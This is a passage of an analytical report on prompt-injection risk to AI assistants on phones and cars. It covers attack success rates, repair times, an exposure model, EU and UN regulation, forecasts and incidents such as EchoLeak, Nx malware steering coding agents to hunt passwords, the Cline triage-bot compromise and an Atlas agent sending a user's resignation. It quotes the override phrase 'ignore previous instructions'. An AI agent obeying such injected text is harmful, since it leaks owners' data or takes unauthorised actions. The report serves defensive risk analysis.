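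Astra's improvement looks much bigger in OpenAI's own test, which uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time. For Astra, the rate was 0.21%, about 18 times lower. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker, a method Nasr and colleagues thought more promising than training on a fixed list of attacks. As they would expect, Astra seems to resist that attacker better than it resists human attackers. The threefold improvement on attacks written by people is therefore probably a better guide to how well Astra would resist a new attacker.

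Opus 5 did best in browsers, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. That limit doesn't apply to next year's attacks, because the test scenarios aren't a random sample of them.

Models that anyone can download vary much more. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 11 of them on two tests based on published benchmarks, one of them AgentDojo. On the AgentDojo-based test, attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 3.1%. DeepSeek's previous Flash model scored 17.9%, so a carmaker that built its assistant on that version could make it much more resistant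 by switching to the new one. But even a score of zero on this test is weak evidence of safety, because adaptive attacks easily raised low success rates on AgentDojo itself.

The best figures are for Claude and GPT models, but the built-in assistants on most phones and many cars use Gemini. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5% of attempts, while attacks on Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Schneier's figures, Muse Spark was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, so if the comparison included a Gemini model, attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts more than 16.5% of the time.

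The competition's percentages also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants made about 272,000 attempts but submitted only about 68,000 for judging, after seeing how the agent had responded. The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Unlike a stranger sending a text message, participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn of the conversation.

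For an attacker with many targets, single attempts on many phones matter more than repeated attempts on one phone, because a hundred strange messages to one person are conspicuous. One message to each of a million phones is ordinary spam, and a 0.2% success rate would give 2,000 successes if every assistant read the message. The attacker can also practise first. Dziemian and colleagues found attack templates that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, and people were still finding new attacks at about the same rate after 272,000 attempts.

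### How long a repair takes

A maker can fix a reported flaw much faster than it can make a model resistant to prompt injection in general. SafeBreach reported the Gemini notification flaw to Google in August 2025, and Google fixed it in November, according to SC Media's *Android Gemini prompt injection flaw patched by Google*. Google made the fix on its servers, so owners didn't have to install anything.

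Apple received RSAC's report on 15 October 2025 and had fixed its on-device model in iOS 26.4 by the time RSAC published in April 2026, so the fix took at most about six months. Fox News reports that Apple has not publicly described every change, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the update protects against a modified attack.

Owners still had to install Apple's repair once it was written. That difference is clearer than the one in writing time, because two cases are too few to show that server-side repairs take half as long to write.

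| Kind of repair | What it can change | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| On the maker's servers | a model that runs there, its instructions and classifiers | only the maker's own work |
| App update | the assistant's app on the phone | an owner who has turned off automatic updates |
| System update | an on-device model, permissions, the system's own confirmation requests | the phone maker's testing, and the owner |
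| Vehicle update | the car's software and the functions open to the assistant | the carmaker's testing, a poor connection, and the owner |

The Jeep hack of 2015 shows how much faster a fix on the network can be than a fix in the car. The mobile network operator, Sprint, blocked the attackers' route on its own network within days, without any action by the owners. To repair the cars, Chrysler posted USB sticks to owners or had dealers install the new software. Over-the-air updates are much better than USB sticks, but GM's Gemini rollout was still due to take several months. An urgent repair might go faster, though it would still have to reach cars that spend weeks in an underground garage.

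The Gemini model used in cars runs on Google's servers, so if Google improves a classifier there, phones and cars should both benefit without an update. But removing a function that the carmaker shouldn't have given the assistant may require new software in the car, unless Google can block the function remotely.

Support periods matter most for the parts that run on the device. Google promises seven years of updates for the Pixel 8 and later phones, and Samsung promises the same for its main Galaxy phones since the S24. Cheap Android phones often get between two and four years. In the United Kingdom, Apple has committed to at least five years of updates for recent iPhones, and it usually provides more. The oldest iPhones that can run Siri AI came out in September 2023, so their five-year minimum lasts until September 2028.

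Cars last much longer. The average car in use in the United States was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility. GM includes basic OnStar service for eight years with cars from model year 2025 onwards, so many of those cars will probably still be on the road after the included service ends. A carmaker can also lose its connection to old cars for reasons outside its control. When AT&T shut down its 3G network in 2022, many older American cars lost their connected services.

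An assistant can keep getting updates after the operating system it runs on has stopped getting them. Gemini works on Android 10, for which Google stopped issuing security patches in 2023. Google can keep improving the model for those phones, but their owners won't get new protections that depend on the operating system, such as stricter rules about which apps an assistant may control.

Repairs are also only partial, and SafeBreach got past the defences Google had added after the calendar attacks. A patch to ordinary software can remove a particular bug for good, but a classifier trained on an earlier attack leaves the model as easy to confuse as before. The maker therefore has to be ready to respond again, and it has an advantage if it can do so on its own servers.

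### Can design solve the problem?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects some risk of prompt injection to remain whatever designers do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said something similar in December 2025, and Anthropic wrote that no browser agent is immune. On this view, a maker should limit what the assistant can do, monitor its actions and fix problems quickly.

Supporters of secure design are more hopeful. The CaMeL researchers claim to defeat prompt injection "by design", and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically. A deterministic rule gives the same answer every time, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording a message or trying a thousand times. If the labels and rules are correct, this is much better than a defence that lets 0.2% of attacks succeed.

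The two sides disagree less than this suggests. CaMeL's design is consistent with David C's view of language models, since it assumes that an attacker can completely fool the model that reads untrusted content. The dispute is over how many useful tasks can have their plan fixed before the assistant reads anything from a stranger. If the share on phones is close to the 77% that CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo, makers could remove most of the risk of unauthorised actions and accept some inconvenience. If owners mainly want an assistant that reads their messages and works out what to do, untrusted content has to influence its actions, and makers can only contain the damage.

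The defences that Google listed after the calendar attacks can reduce the attacks' success rate, but none of them keeps a stranger's text away from the model that chooses the actions. An assistant could do that by fixing its plan before it reads any outside text. Cars look like a good place to start, because most of what drivers ask for probably needs no outside content, such as setting the temperature, playing music or sending a dictated text. The plan can also be fixed in advance for some requests that do need outside content, such as finding the location of a football match in an email thread and navigating there. Nobody seems to have measured this defence on phones or in cars.

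## What determines how fast exposure grows?

More people may get an assistant while each assistant becomes harder to fool, so exposure can rise or fall depending on which change is faster. A simple accounting model shows how such changes combine. It is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it against real attacks:

H = N × u × k × p

H is the expected number of successful attacks a year, N is the number of devices with the assistant, and u is the share of those devices on which people use it. On each device in use, the assistant reads k items a year that an attacker wrote, and each succeeds with probability p. Here k combines the first section's separate terms for how much an assistant reads and how much of that is malicious.

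### A worked example

The numbers in this table are hypothetical. A k of 0.01 means the assistant reads one malicious item a year for every hundred devices in use.

| Situation | N | u | k | p | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 million | 25% | 0.01 | 20% | 2,000 |
| More devices and use, better defences | 8 million | 50% | 0.02 | 2% | 1,600 |
| Attackers adapt | 8 million | 50% | 0.02 | 10% | 8,000 |

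In the second row, N, u and k have each doubled, which would multiply H by eight if p stayed at 20%. To keep H at 2,000, the maker would have to cut p to 2.5%. It has cut p slightly further, so the number of successful attacks falls. In the third row, attackers have found new wordings and p is back up to 10%. The maker could still truthfully say its assistant is twice as hard to fool as at the start, but there are now four times as many successful attacks.

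If N grows by 20% a year, u by 30% and k by 50%, H multiplies by 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 2.34 each year. p would have to fall by 57% a year to hold H steady. A one-time tenfold reduction in p would offset less than three years of this growth.

H counts a spoken advertisement and a stolen mailbox equally, but total harm also depends on what the assistant can reach. If the average successful attack costs its victim $20 in the first row and $500 in the second, because the assistant can now pay bills, total losses rise from $40,000 to $800,000 even though the number of successful attacks has fallen.

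### Why a shared model makes failures simultaneous

H is an average, so it doesn't show how much the number of successful attacks varies from year to year. In the second row of the table, assistants read 80,000 malicious items a year and 2% of them succeed. If each item succeeds or fails independently, the number of successes in a year will nearly always be between about 1,520 and 1,680. But suppose every device has the same model and all the attackers use the same text, which works either everywhere or nowhere. If the text has a 2% chance of working each year, the average is still 1,600, with no successful attacks in 49 years out of 50 and 80,000 in the other.

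Real assistants are somewhere in between. If the outcomes of any two items have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total over *n* items is

√( *n* *p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] )

With no correlation, this is about 40 attacks. With a correlation of just 0.01, it is about 1,120, and a year with twice the average number of attacks would not be very surprising. The worst years would probably be worse than this suggests, because k would rise as well. An attacker who found a text that worked everywhere would send it to as many people as possible, and the assistant in this example runs on 4 million devices.

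Phones already share some of this risk, because Siri's most capable cloud model is based on Google's Gemini. Sullivan, citing Bloomberg, puts Apple's licence at about $1 billion a year. Nobody seems to have published a test of the same attack texts on both Siri and Gemini. Buying models from different suppliers should reduce the shared risk but not remove it, since some attack templates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition worked on several families of models.

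Repairs on the maker's servers are simultaneous too, so the damage depends largely on how much time passes between a failure and its repair.

### Default settings and updates

A default setting can raise N without any owner making a decision. Google's compulsory switch from Assistant to Gemini did this on phones, while GM asked drivers to opt in. No maker has published a comparison of the two approaches, but defaults have large effects elsewhere. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that 86% of new employees at an American company were in its pension plan when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of earlier hires, who had to sign up.

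Pension contributions continue without further action after enrolment, but an assistant does little until somebody talks to it. Defaults therefore probably raise N more than u. They can also affect k; for example, Google Calendar's default of accepting invitations from everyone lets strangers put text where Gemini will read it.

A maker can reverse a default when customers object. Microsoft's Recall feature stores frequent screenshots of what people do on their PCs. According to Windows Latest, Microsoft delayed Recall and made it opt-in after security researchers and users protested, and apps such as Signal and the Brave browser still block it. Later Windows agent features were off by default from the start. Public anger over privacy seems to have slowed Microsoft at least once, though the problem with Recall was easier for people to see than a prompt injection is.

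### New sources and permissions

Each new source adds to the outside text an assistant reads. If it reads 2,000 outside items a year and five in a million are malicious, then k, the expected number of malicious items it reads in a year, is 0.01. Connecting it to another source of the same size doubles k if attackers are equally active there. They usually won't be, since anyone can send a text message but few people can edit a family's shared shopping list. Exposure therefore depends more on who can write to the sources than on how many there are.

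The October update that Diaz reported, which lets Gemini in cars draw on the driver's Google apps, probably raises k without changing N.

An assistant that offers unprompted suggestions reads outside text before its owner asks for anything. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a web page on opening Android to rival assistants, describes a phone that shows its owner a flight number from an email when her partner messages to ask about the flight. The software has to read the partner's message to do this. In the Gemini calendar attacks, the attacker had to wait for the owner to ask about her meetings. Proactive features could remove that wait, and u would come close to 100% on every phone that had them switched on. The risk is smaller if the part that makes suggestions can't use any tools.

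Permissions mostly affect how much harm each successful injection does. A calendar assistant that gains permission to send email reads no more than before, but an injected instruction can now make it send the calendar to a stranger.

### Autonomy and fewer confirmation requests

The chance of success, p, depends on the model and on whatever checks its actions. If the model follows a malicious item with probability *f*, and the owner then refuses the action with probability *s*, then

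*p* = *f* × (1 − *s*)

If the model follows 4% of malicious items and owners refuse three-quarters of the resulting confirmation requests, p is 1%. If the maker then stops asking for confirmation, p rises to 4%, which would cancel a fourfold improvement in the model. But if owners refuse only one in ten of these requests, p is already 3.6%, and removing the requests makes little difference.

Nobody seems to have measured how often owners of phones or cars refuse a bad request. The closest evidence comes from web browsers. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported in 2013 that, in ordinary use, people continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings and 33% of Firefox's when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity. Differences in warning design may explain some of that gap. These figures don't apply directly to assistants, partly because many of the browser warnings were false alarms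 that people were right to ignore.

Makers have a strong reason to have their assistants ask the owner less often, because an assistant that asks about everything saves little work. According to the Commission's page, screen automation on Android runs in a separate virtual window so that the owner can do something else. The owner is then unlikely to notice if the assistant opens the wrong app. Longer tasks also raise k, because the assistant reads more pages and messages for each request.

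### Attackers' costs and rewards

The attacker's behaviour determines a large part of k, and it depends on money. If an attacker sends *n* messages, the expected profit is

profit = *n* × (*a* × *p* × *v* − *c*) − F

where *a* is the share of recipients whose assistant reads the message, *v* is the average gain from a success, *c* is the cost of sending one message and F is the cost of developing the attack. Suppose a quarter of recipients have such an assistant, 0.2% of attacks succeed, each success earns $50, and a message costs one cent. The attacker makes 1.5 cents per message. If the attack cost $30,000 to develop, he breaks even after 2 million messages. If half of recipients have such an assistant, he earns 4 cents per message and breaks even after 750,000.

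This is why k may jump as assistants spread. An attack that isn't worth developing for a small population can become profitable when the population grows, even if the model is no easier to fool. It is also why defenders don't need to reduce p to zero. In the first case, an attacker with a success rate below 0.08% loses money on every message, however many he sends. The threshold is far lower for emails and calendar invitations, which cost much less than a cent each to send.

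There is some evidence that attacks are easy to carry out, since the calendar attacks on Gemini needed little more than a laptop and an email address. Nassi and colleagues believed that, in early 2025, applications built on language models were more susceptible to such attacks than to traditional memory bugs. Later defences have presumably increased the effort needed to develop an attack, while programs that write and revise attacks automatically reduce it.

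There is much less evidence on how much attackers gain. Opening a stranger's windows earns an attacker nothing unless someone is there to break in, and a list of somebody's meetings is valuable mainly to people already interested in that person. Stolen login codes and payments are valuable whoever the victim is. But ordinary phishing costs about as much to send as prompt injection and already works on people, so most criminals have little reason to switch until injection earns more per message. A stalker or spy who is after a particular victim may not care about the average profit.

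### Competition among vendors

Windows Latest argues that Microsoft feels it can't step back from AI while Apple improves its assistant and Google prepares to enter the PC market with a new operating system. This interpretation of Microsoft's motives is plausible, because people can see a rival's new feature the day it launches but not the security work that delayed a competitor.

A large maker can choose to delay a product despite the pressure to release it. Apple promised the new Siri, then delayed it repeatedly over two years, though we can't tell how much of that delay was due to security.

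Competition could also reduce p. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish test results for prompt injection, and a carmaker can use them to choose between models. A phone buyer has no similar results to compare, so she is more likely to choose based on features.

Regulators are also pushing for more competition. In June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). The order covers the interface that businesses use to talk to customers, so people can message more assistants, but those assistants shouldn't be able to read their other chats. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that the UK competition authority has proposed adding AI assistants to the screens where Android and Chrome users choose a search engine. That would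 probably raise u a little.

### Rules for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 is the main cybersecurity rule for cars. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a carmaker must have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to that vehicle, and monitor attacks after sale. In the EU, the rule has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates and requires carmakers to check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved.

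The 2021 engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do this work, including the kind of risk assessment that Nassi and colleagues adapted for Gemini. Carmakers use the standard to show that they comply with Regulation 155, though it isn't law itself.

Neither rule was written with language models in mind, but a carmaker doing a serious risk assessment would have to consider an assistant that reads strangers' messages. Regulation 155's list of threats already includes unauthorised access to the owner's address book and location. These rules could slow the growth of exposure by making carmakers think before they give the assistant a new function. But they set no maximum for p, and much of an assistant's risk comes from a model that Google can change on its own servers.

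The two regulations also don't cover the roughly 4 million GM cars eligible for Gemini in the United States, because the country doesn't use the UN system of approvals.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and UK law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network, including phones, computers and their software. It largely leaves out cars because, according to a European Commission explanatory memorandum, another EU law already makes Regulation 155 compulsory for them.

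The EU Cyber Resilience Act exempts systems that come inside an approved vehicle, but not the same systems sold separately, according to Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*. It therefore probably exempts a car's own computer running Gemini, but not a phone running Gemini through Android Auto.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes its website for these reports in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Automotive IQ's *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days. For an exploited vulnerability, the 14 days start once a fix or workaround is available.

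The reporting duty also covers old products, including ones the maker no longer supports, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. But a maker has to report only what it knows about, and an injected instruction may look like an ordinary request in its records, so many attacks could go unreported. Findings from researchers who attack their own accounts, as Nassi and colleagues did, wouldn't trigger the duty on their own, because those researchers aren't malicious attackers.

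Reporting doesn't prevent attacks directly, but Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) predicts that it will put more pressure on companies to fix vulnerabilities. It could also give authorities their first systematic figures on real attacks, though the reports go to them, not the public.

The Act's other duties, which start on 11 December 2027, include secure default settings and a smaller attack surface, which would directly affect N and k. Addleshaw Goddard notes that these duties generally apply to products sold before that date only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. They will therefore not apply to most phones now in use. It is unclear whether an update that turned an old phone's assistant into an agent would count as a substantial modification.

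UK law requires less. Since April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices. It also requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security problems and to state how long they will provide security updates, which is why Apple published its five-year commitment for iPhones. The law sets no minimum support period and exempts most laptops and desktop computers, and the government moved in 2025 to exempt vehicles too. None of the three requirements helps prevent prompt injection, though buyers can at least see how long they will get security fixes.

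### Access for rival assistants in the EU

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, could make exposure grow faster. On 16 July 2026, the Commission decided that Google must give rival assistants the same access that Gemini has to 11 Android features. These include controlling other apps through the screen, using data that apps store on the phone, receiving live input from the microphone and camera, and running in the background. Google has until 1 August 2027 to provide nearly all of this access. About 60% of mobile users in the EU use Android.

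The decision is binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The procedure itself carries no fines, but a company that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

N may hardly change, since most of these phones already have Gemini. But u would rise if people who ignore Gemini used ChatGPT or another assistant instead, and k would rise if two assistants read the same messages. The effect on p depends on which rivals people choose, since some may resist injection better than Gemini and others worse.

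Having more assistants should make them less likely to fail at the same time, but the reduction may be smaller than you would expect from the number of brands. Google must let rivals call the small Gemini models that run on the phone, so another company's assistant may use Google's model for part of its work.

As a security measure, the Commission lets Google require rivals to obtain a certificate for five of the features, including screen control and access to stored app data. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) quotes one of the conditions, that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and objects that the phrase is too vague to test. Google may also suspend a certified assistant if consistent evidence shows that it is causing serious and immediate harm. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let a platform owner judge which rivals to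 trust. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the most likely reason for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the headphones and watches covered by the Apple decision.

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027. The certificate could keep p low for every rival that wants these features if the terms include a test with adaptive attacks and a maximum success rate, but it will do little to limit p if they require only written policies.

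Live input from the microphone, camera and screen isn't among the five features. An uncertified assistant could therefore, with the owner's consent, read private messages and strangers' text from the screen, and send data out over the phone's internet connection. That would meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Google may still take other measures that are strictly necessary to protect the system, so this gap may be smaller in practice.

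Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, saying the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Hindustan Times, *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*). Macfarlanes reported on 2 November that Google had also asked for a temporary suspension. Public reports suggest this request concerns only a separate duty to share search data, so Google probably still has to meet the Android deadline while the court considers the case.

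So far, the same law has reduced exposure on iPhones, because Apple has withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple claims in a June statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, that regulators would make it give any assistant nearly unlimited access to a device, without the owner's ongoing visibility and control. The Commission rejected Apple's proposal to let rivals reach the same features as Siri through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, which Apple wanted 18 months to introduce.

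iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* reports, citing Reuters, that Apple was told in reply that withholding Siri AI is its decision alone. Heute's *Apple-KI* reports that Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman considers the end of March 2027 the best case for a launch.

Apple is right that researchers have hijacked assistants to steal data, but the same could happen to Siri, which Apple does offer on Macs in the EU. Its argument depends on whether rivals would be less careful than Apple. Apple and Google both have a commercial interest in keeping those rivals out, and the Commission, whose job here is to promote competition, has reason to play down the risk. None of them has published attack success rates for rival assistants with and without the proposed access.

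### What is measured, and what a vendor can change

Only some of the terms rest on measurements, and vendors control some of them much better than others.

| Factor | What is known | How fast a vendor can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with the assistant (N) | partly measured, but makers mostly publish how many are eligible | weeks or months by update |
| Share in use (u) | makers can measure it but publish little; outsiders guess | days, by changing a default |
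| Outside items read (part of k) | makers could count them; outsiders guess | hours or days if the source connects through the maker's servers |
| Share of items that are malicious (part of k) | a guess | the attacker decides; the vendor can only filter |
| Chance of success (p) | measured in tests, not on phones or cars in ordinary use | days for a classifier on a server, months for a better model |
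| Harm per success | the functions are known, the losses are a guess | days to block a function on a server, longer if the device needs an update |
| Correlation between failures | a guess | slowly, by adding a model from another supplier |

The times in the last column are rough estimates. A fix on a server can be slow too, as when Google took about three months to fix what SafeBreach had reported.

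Vendors talk mostly about making the model harder to fool (lowering p), but in an emergency it is easier to limit what the model reads (lowering k). A maker could stop its assistant from reading messages from anyone outside the owner's contacts. If nine out of ten malicious items came from such senders, that would cut successful attacks as much as making the model ten times harder to fool, without any retraining. The owner would then have to open messages from people outside her contacts, such as a plumber, herself.

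## What do forecasts say, and what does the record of real attacks show?

Many people have predicted attacks on AI assistants, but few of their predictions can be checked. A checkable forecast needs a date, something to count and ideally a probability. The few forecasts with numbers are about companies, so they are only an indirect guide to attacks on phones and cars.

### Forecasts with numbers or probabilities

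Gartner has made the most specific predictions. In late 2024 it predicted that by 2028 companies would trace a quarter of their breaches to the abuse of AI agents, according to Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024). Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches covered 12,195 confirmed cases, a quarter of which would be about 3,000. But Gartner includes abuse by malicious insiders, so an employee who asks the company's agent for salary records he isn't supposed to see would count, even without any injected text.

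In June 2026, Gartner (2026) again forecast 25% for the same year, but now expected those breaches to come through agents because of weak policy controls and poor "machine identities", the accounts and credentials that programs use. If an agent with a properly managed account obeyed a malicious email, the breach would fit the 2024 forecast but perhaps not the 2026 one, so one forecast could prove right and the other wrong.

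In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. The share would have to grow by about 41% a year. This is the easiest of Gartner's forecasts to check because it has a baseline, but outsiders still can't easily check it because the result depends on what Gartner counts as a minor incident. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 half of companies' incident response work would focus on incidents involving custom-built AI applications, which wouldn't normally include an assistant that comes with a phone.

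The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) states probabilities in words that stand for fixed ranges. In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the agency wrote that as organisations connect AI to their data and other systems, attackers will "almost certainly" exploit the connection. On the British government's scale, that means a probability of at least 95%. The NCSC listed direct and indirect prompt injection among the techniques that could already do this, along with software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with something the victim installs.

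The NCSC was very confident, but it didn't predict much. It didn't say how many attacks to expect, so one serious case using any of those techniques would arguably make its forecast correct.

### General warnings

David C of the NCSC warned in December 2025 that a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection "may follow" if developers build language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection. He thinks the two kinds of attack differ technically but compared their histories. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins to bring about safer defaults.

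This warning is conditional and has no date, so nobody can score it as right or wrong. But the comparison with SQL injection suggests that seeing few attacks in the first few years is weak evidence that they will stay rare. SQL injection took more than ten years to reach its peak, and the same delay after 2022 would put the peak for prompt injection in the 2030s. It could come sooner, because companies are adding language models to existing products through software updates.

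OpenAI and Google both expect prompt injection to remain a problem. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it expected to reduce the real-world risk over years of work. At Google, Gavish (2026) similarly wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't the kind of problem you solve and move on from. Both companies sell assistants, so they have little reason to exaggerate the danger, though calling the problem permanent also makes their future failures easier to excuse.

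OpenAI also aims to find new kinds of attack before criminals use them. It trained a model to attack Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, and let the model test each attack in a simulator. In one successful attack, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read a malicious email already in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI is meeting its goal only if they knew when it found each kind of attack and when anyone first saw that kind in real use.

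### How the warnings have turned out

The dates that Gartner and the NCSC set have not yet passed. The warnings from 2023 had no deadlines, but they are old enough to judge. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues predicted data theft and email worms once assistants could read and send mail. In August, the NCSC warned about building models like ChatGPT into other services. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* reports that the agency considered even our understanding of the technology to be "in beta".

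These warnings were right about the weakness. Researchers have since hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations and notifications. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. An attacker could make Copilot leak company data by sending one email, without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

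There is much less evidence that criminals have used such attacks on phones. Lautier reports that, according to RSAC, there was no trace of anyone exploiting the flaw in Apple's on-device model. Mondo, a Bosnian news site, says there is no evidence that real attackers used SafeBreach's notification attack on Gemini, but it gives no source. Neither RSAC nor SafeBreach can see what happens on other people's phones, so their not knowing of any victims is only weak evidence that there were none. Google could look for signs of the Gemini attack in its server records. Apple would find it harder to detect attacks on its model, because an app can use the on-device model without sending anything to Apple.

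There seems to be no public demonstration of prompt injection against an assistant in a production car, so it would be even more surprising to find records of criminals attacking one.

The clearest malicious cases involve software developers' computers. In August 2025, somebody published malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming tool. Once installed, the malware looked for coding agents such as Claude Code and prompted them to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. This was prompt injection in a broad sense, but the attacker already had a program running with the owner's permissions. The agents made the search easier but gave the attacker little new access.

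In February 2026, an attacker seems to have used prompt injection to gain initial access in an attack on Cline, a coding assistant. Cline's makers used a bot running on Claude to sort bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use a malicious report title to take over the bot and, after several further steps, expose the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Eight days after he published this, someone used a stolen key to release a version that also installed OpenClaw, another agent, without the user's consent. People downloaded that version about 4,000 times before Cline's makers withdrew it.

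The injected text in that case attacked a bot on a server, and the users' computers then received ordinary software. A survey of hijacked desktop assistants would have missed all of those computers.

The Cline case probably makes the NCSC's forecast correct, since the attacker used an AI system to reach other systems. The 2023 warnings were right about the flaw, but the predicted wave of attacks on personal assistants has not visibly occurred.

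Counting vulnerability identifiers would not give a better record of real attacks, because an identifier such as EchoLeak's CVE-2025-32711 shows that somebody found a flaw, but not that anybody used it. Reports to bug-bounty programmes, which pay researchers for finding flaws, have the same limitation, and their number may rise just because a company pays more. The 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected include research demonstrations as well as real incidents.

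### Injected instructions on the public web

Web pages are easier to study than private messages because anyone can search them for injected instructions, even without knowing whether an assistant ever obeyed. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of those collected in October 2025 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the matches, because many pages containing such phrases are articles about it. They confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

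Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The researchers sorted these by apparent aim. Some had more than one aim, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injected instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
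| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data targeted only the model's system prompt, and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 instructions, classified as disruption in the table, were attempts to make the model run commands, such as deleting a database.

Most of these instructions are therefore not attacks on people who use assistants. In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 81% of them, often to discourage programs that copy web pages to train AI. Visitors wrote only 2%, in places such as comments. The visitors' share matters because an attacker who can post a comment on a popular site doesn't have to attract readers to a site of his own.

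The instructions also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given the page as plain text did worst, following the instruction in 8.0% of runs. This is a concern for on-device models, which are usually small. In six runs, the model recognised the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

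These rates are far below the 40 to 85% that researchers achieved in attacks on phone agents, partly because most of the web texts were crude. They don't measure how often an assistant would take a harmful action, because the models in this test had no tools. Errors also make the rates for some formats misleadingly low. When models received the full response from the web server, they followed only 0.2% of the instructions, but 26% of those runs ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model.

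The search method was biased towards crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions tried to override the model's task directly, but they had searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They would probably have missed instructions that looked like a normal part of the page, which work best in tests. They would also have missed text in other languages and pages that show the malicious text only to AI agents. Common Crawl also contains no emails, text messages or calendar invitations, which are the main ways a stranger can reach a phone's assistant.

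### Is the number growing?

Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl. It searched for typical phrases, then had Gemini judge the purpose of each match and had people review the results. The number in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and would triple in a year at that rate.

Google didn't publish the underlying counts, though, and described the number of attempts to steal data as small. If it had counted, say, 50 malicious cases in November and 66 in February, the difference could easily be chance. One site with many affected pages can also change the total a lot. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, the second most common wording appeared on 1,463 pages across only two sites.

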